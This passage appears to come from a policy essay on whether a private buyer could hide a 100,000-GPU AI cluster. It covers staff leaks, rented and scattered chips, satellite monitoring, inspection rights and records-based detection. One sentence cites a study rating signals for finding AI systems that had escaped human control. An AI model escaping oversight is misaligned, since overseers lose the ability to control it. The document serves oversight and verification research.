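Recruiting would leave traces even if the buyer were private. When several researchers leave the same laboratory within weeks, their colleagues notice, and reporters who cover the industry usually hear of it. Anyone who knows about the project could also reveal it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one of 50 people would talk is 39%, and for 200 people, about the size of Thinking Machines Lab, it is 87%. The 1% is invented, and people in a close-knit team don't decide independently, but the risk still rises with the number of people, so a secret laboratory would want to stay small. Builders, electricians and delivery drivers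 add many more people, although most of them wouldn't know what the building was for.

A billionaire paying cash could probably keep a 100,000-GPU cluster out of the news for some months, perhaps until it was running. He would have much more trouble keeping it secret for years, because the staff would grow and some of them would leave.

### Rented and scattered chips

A private buyer can rent a cluster instead of building one. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting 100,000 GPUs for 30 days would cost about $216 million, roughly a twentieth of the price of buying them. From outside, a rented cluster looks the same as one its owner is using. When Anthropic leased Colossus 1, for example, the site could have looked the same from the air the next day. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that it may know everything about a building except who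 uses it, because the arrangements are sometimes secret.

A cloud company that rented 100,000 GPUs to a private buyer would know about the rental, and few cloud companies have that many to spare. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do.

Researchers disagree more about chips scattered over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should track chips instead of data centres. They describe 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of around 6 megawatts each, too small for satellites to detect reliably. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres, although with very fast connections between them. Scher and Thiergart expect scattered training to become practical, and say a state could easily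 accept a penalty of, say, 30% for scattering its chips.

FAS has more confidence in monitoring sites by satellite. It cites Heim and Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because they don't show how many chips a building holds or what kind. FAS accepts this but argues that images still provide an independent check on construction and a rough idea of capacity. However, its study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, so it doesn't address the argument about scattering a project across smaller sites.

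Scattering the chips across 20 sites hides the buildings, but the buyer still has to get 100,000 chips from the same few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chips from the factory onwards is workable however small the sites are. The buyer would also need 20 power connections and 20 crews, so more people might talk. Scher and Thiergart themselves write that watching data centres may be enough when a government is regulating companies at home, because companies hide less skilfully than states and are more likely to have whistleblowers. A private buyer in a hurry would probably still build one large site, as xAI did, or rent.

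Better methods will make smaller clusters more capable. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 3,700 in three years and draw around 5 megawatts. Someone could then hide a project that matches today's models, but the leading laboratories would have better ones by that time. Hidden projects are therefore a more serious problem for governments worried about a particular dangerous ability than for anyone looking for a rival at the frontier.

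### Who has the right to look

Anyone can buy satellite images, but every other method in the first table depends on somebody's consent or on legal authority. A utility may refuse to share a customer's records, as Memphis's did. Putting a meter on a private building's supply requires the owner's permission or a law that overrides his refusal. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for checking, while Koopmanschap and Barten set legal and commercial obstacles aside.

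Both therefore assume that someone already has the right to inspect, which may never be true of a private buyer. If no rule limits what he may train, an inspector who found a secret cluster would have nothing to enforce. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which would include Grok-2 by the rough estimate. But the Act applies to models offered in the EU, so a buyer elsewhere who kept his model for his own use might not have to tell anyone.

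Some of the evidence that could reveal a hidden project already exists in scattered records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a LessWrong post, proposes combining these records to find hidden data centres, as investigators combine financial records to find laundered money. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, rate purchasing records and regulatory filings as easy to collect and moderately useful, although they were looking for AI systems that had escaped human control. Checks on money laundering work largely because the law makes banks report suspicious payments. Private researchers can combine public records, but they can't make a chip dealer or a cloud company report a customer.

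Baker and colleagues warn that checking on AI projects could expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever does the checking. They suggest limiting checks to projects that use thousands of chips for months. A 100,000-GPU cluster would be far above that threshold, so a government could write a rule that covered it and exempted small laboratories.
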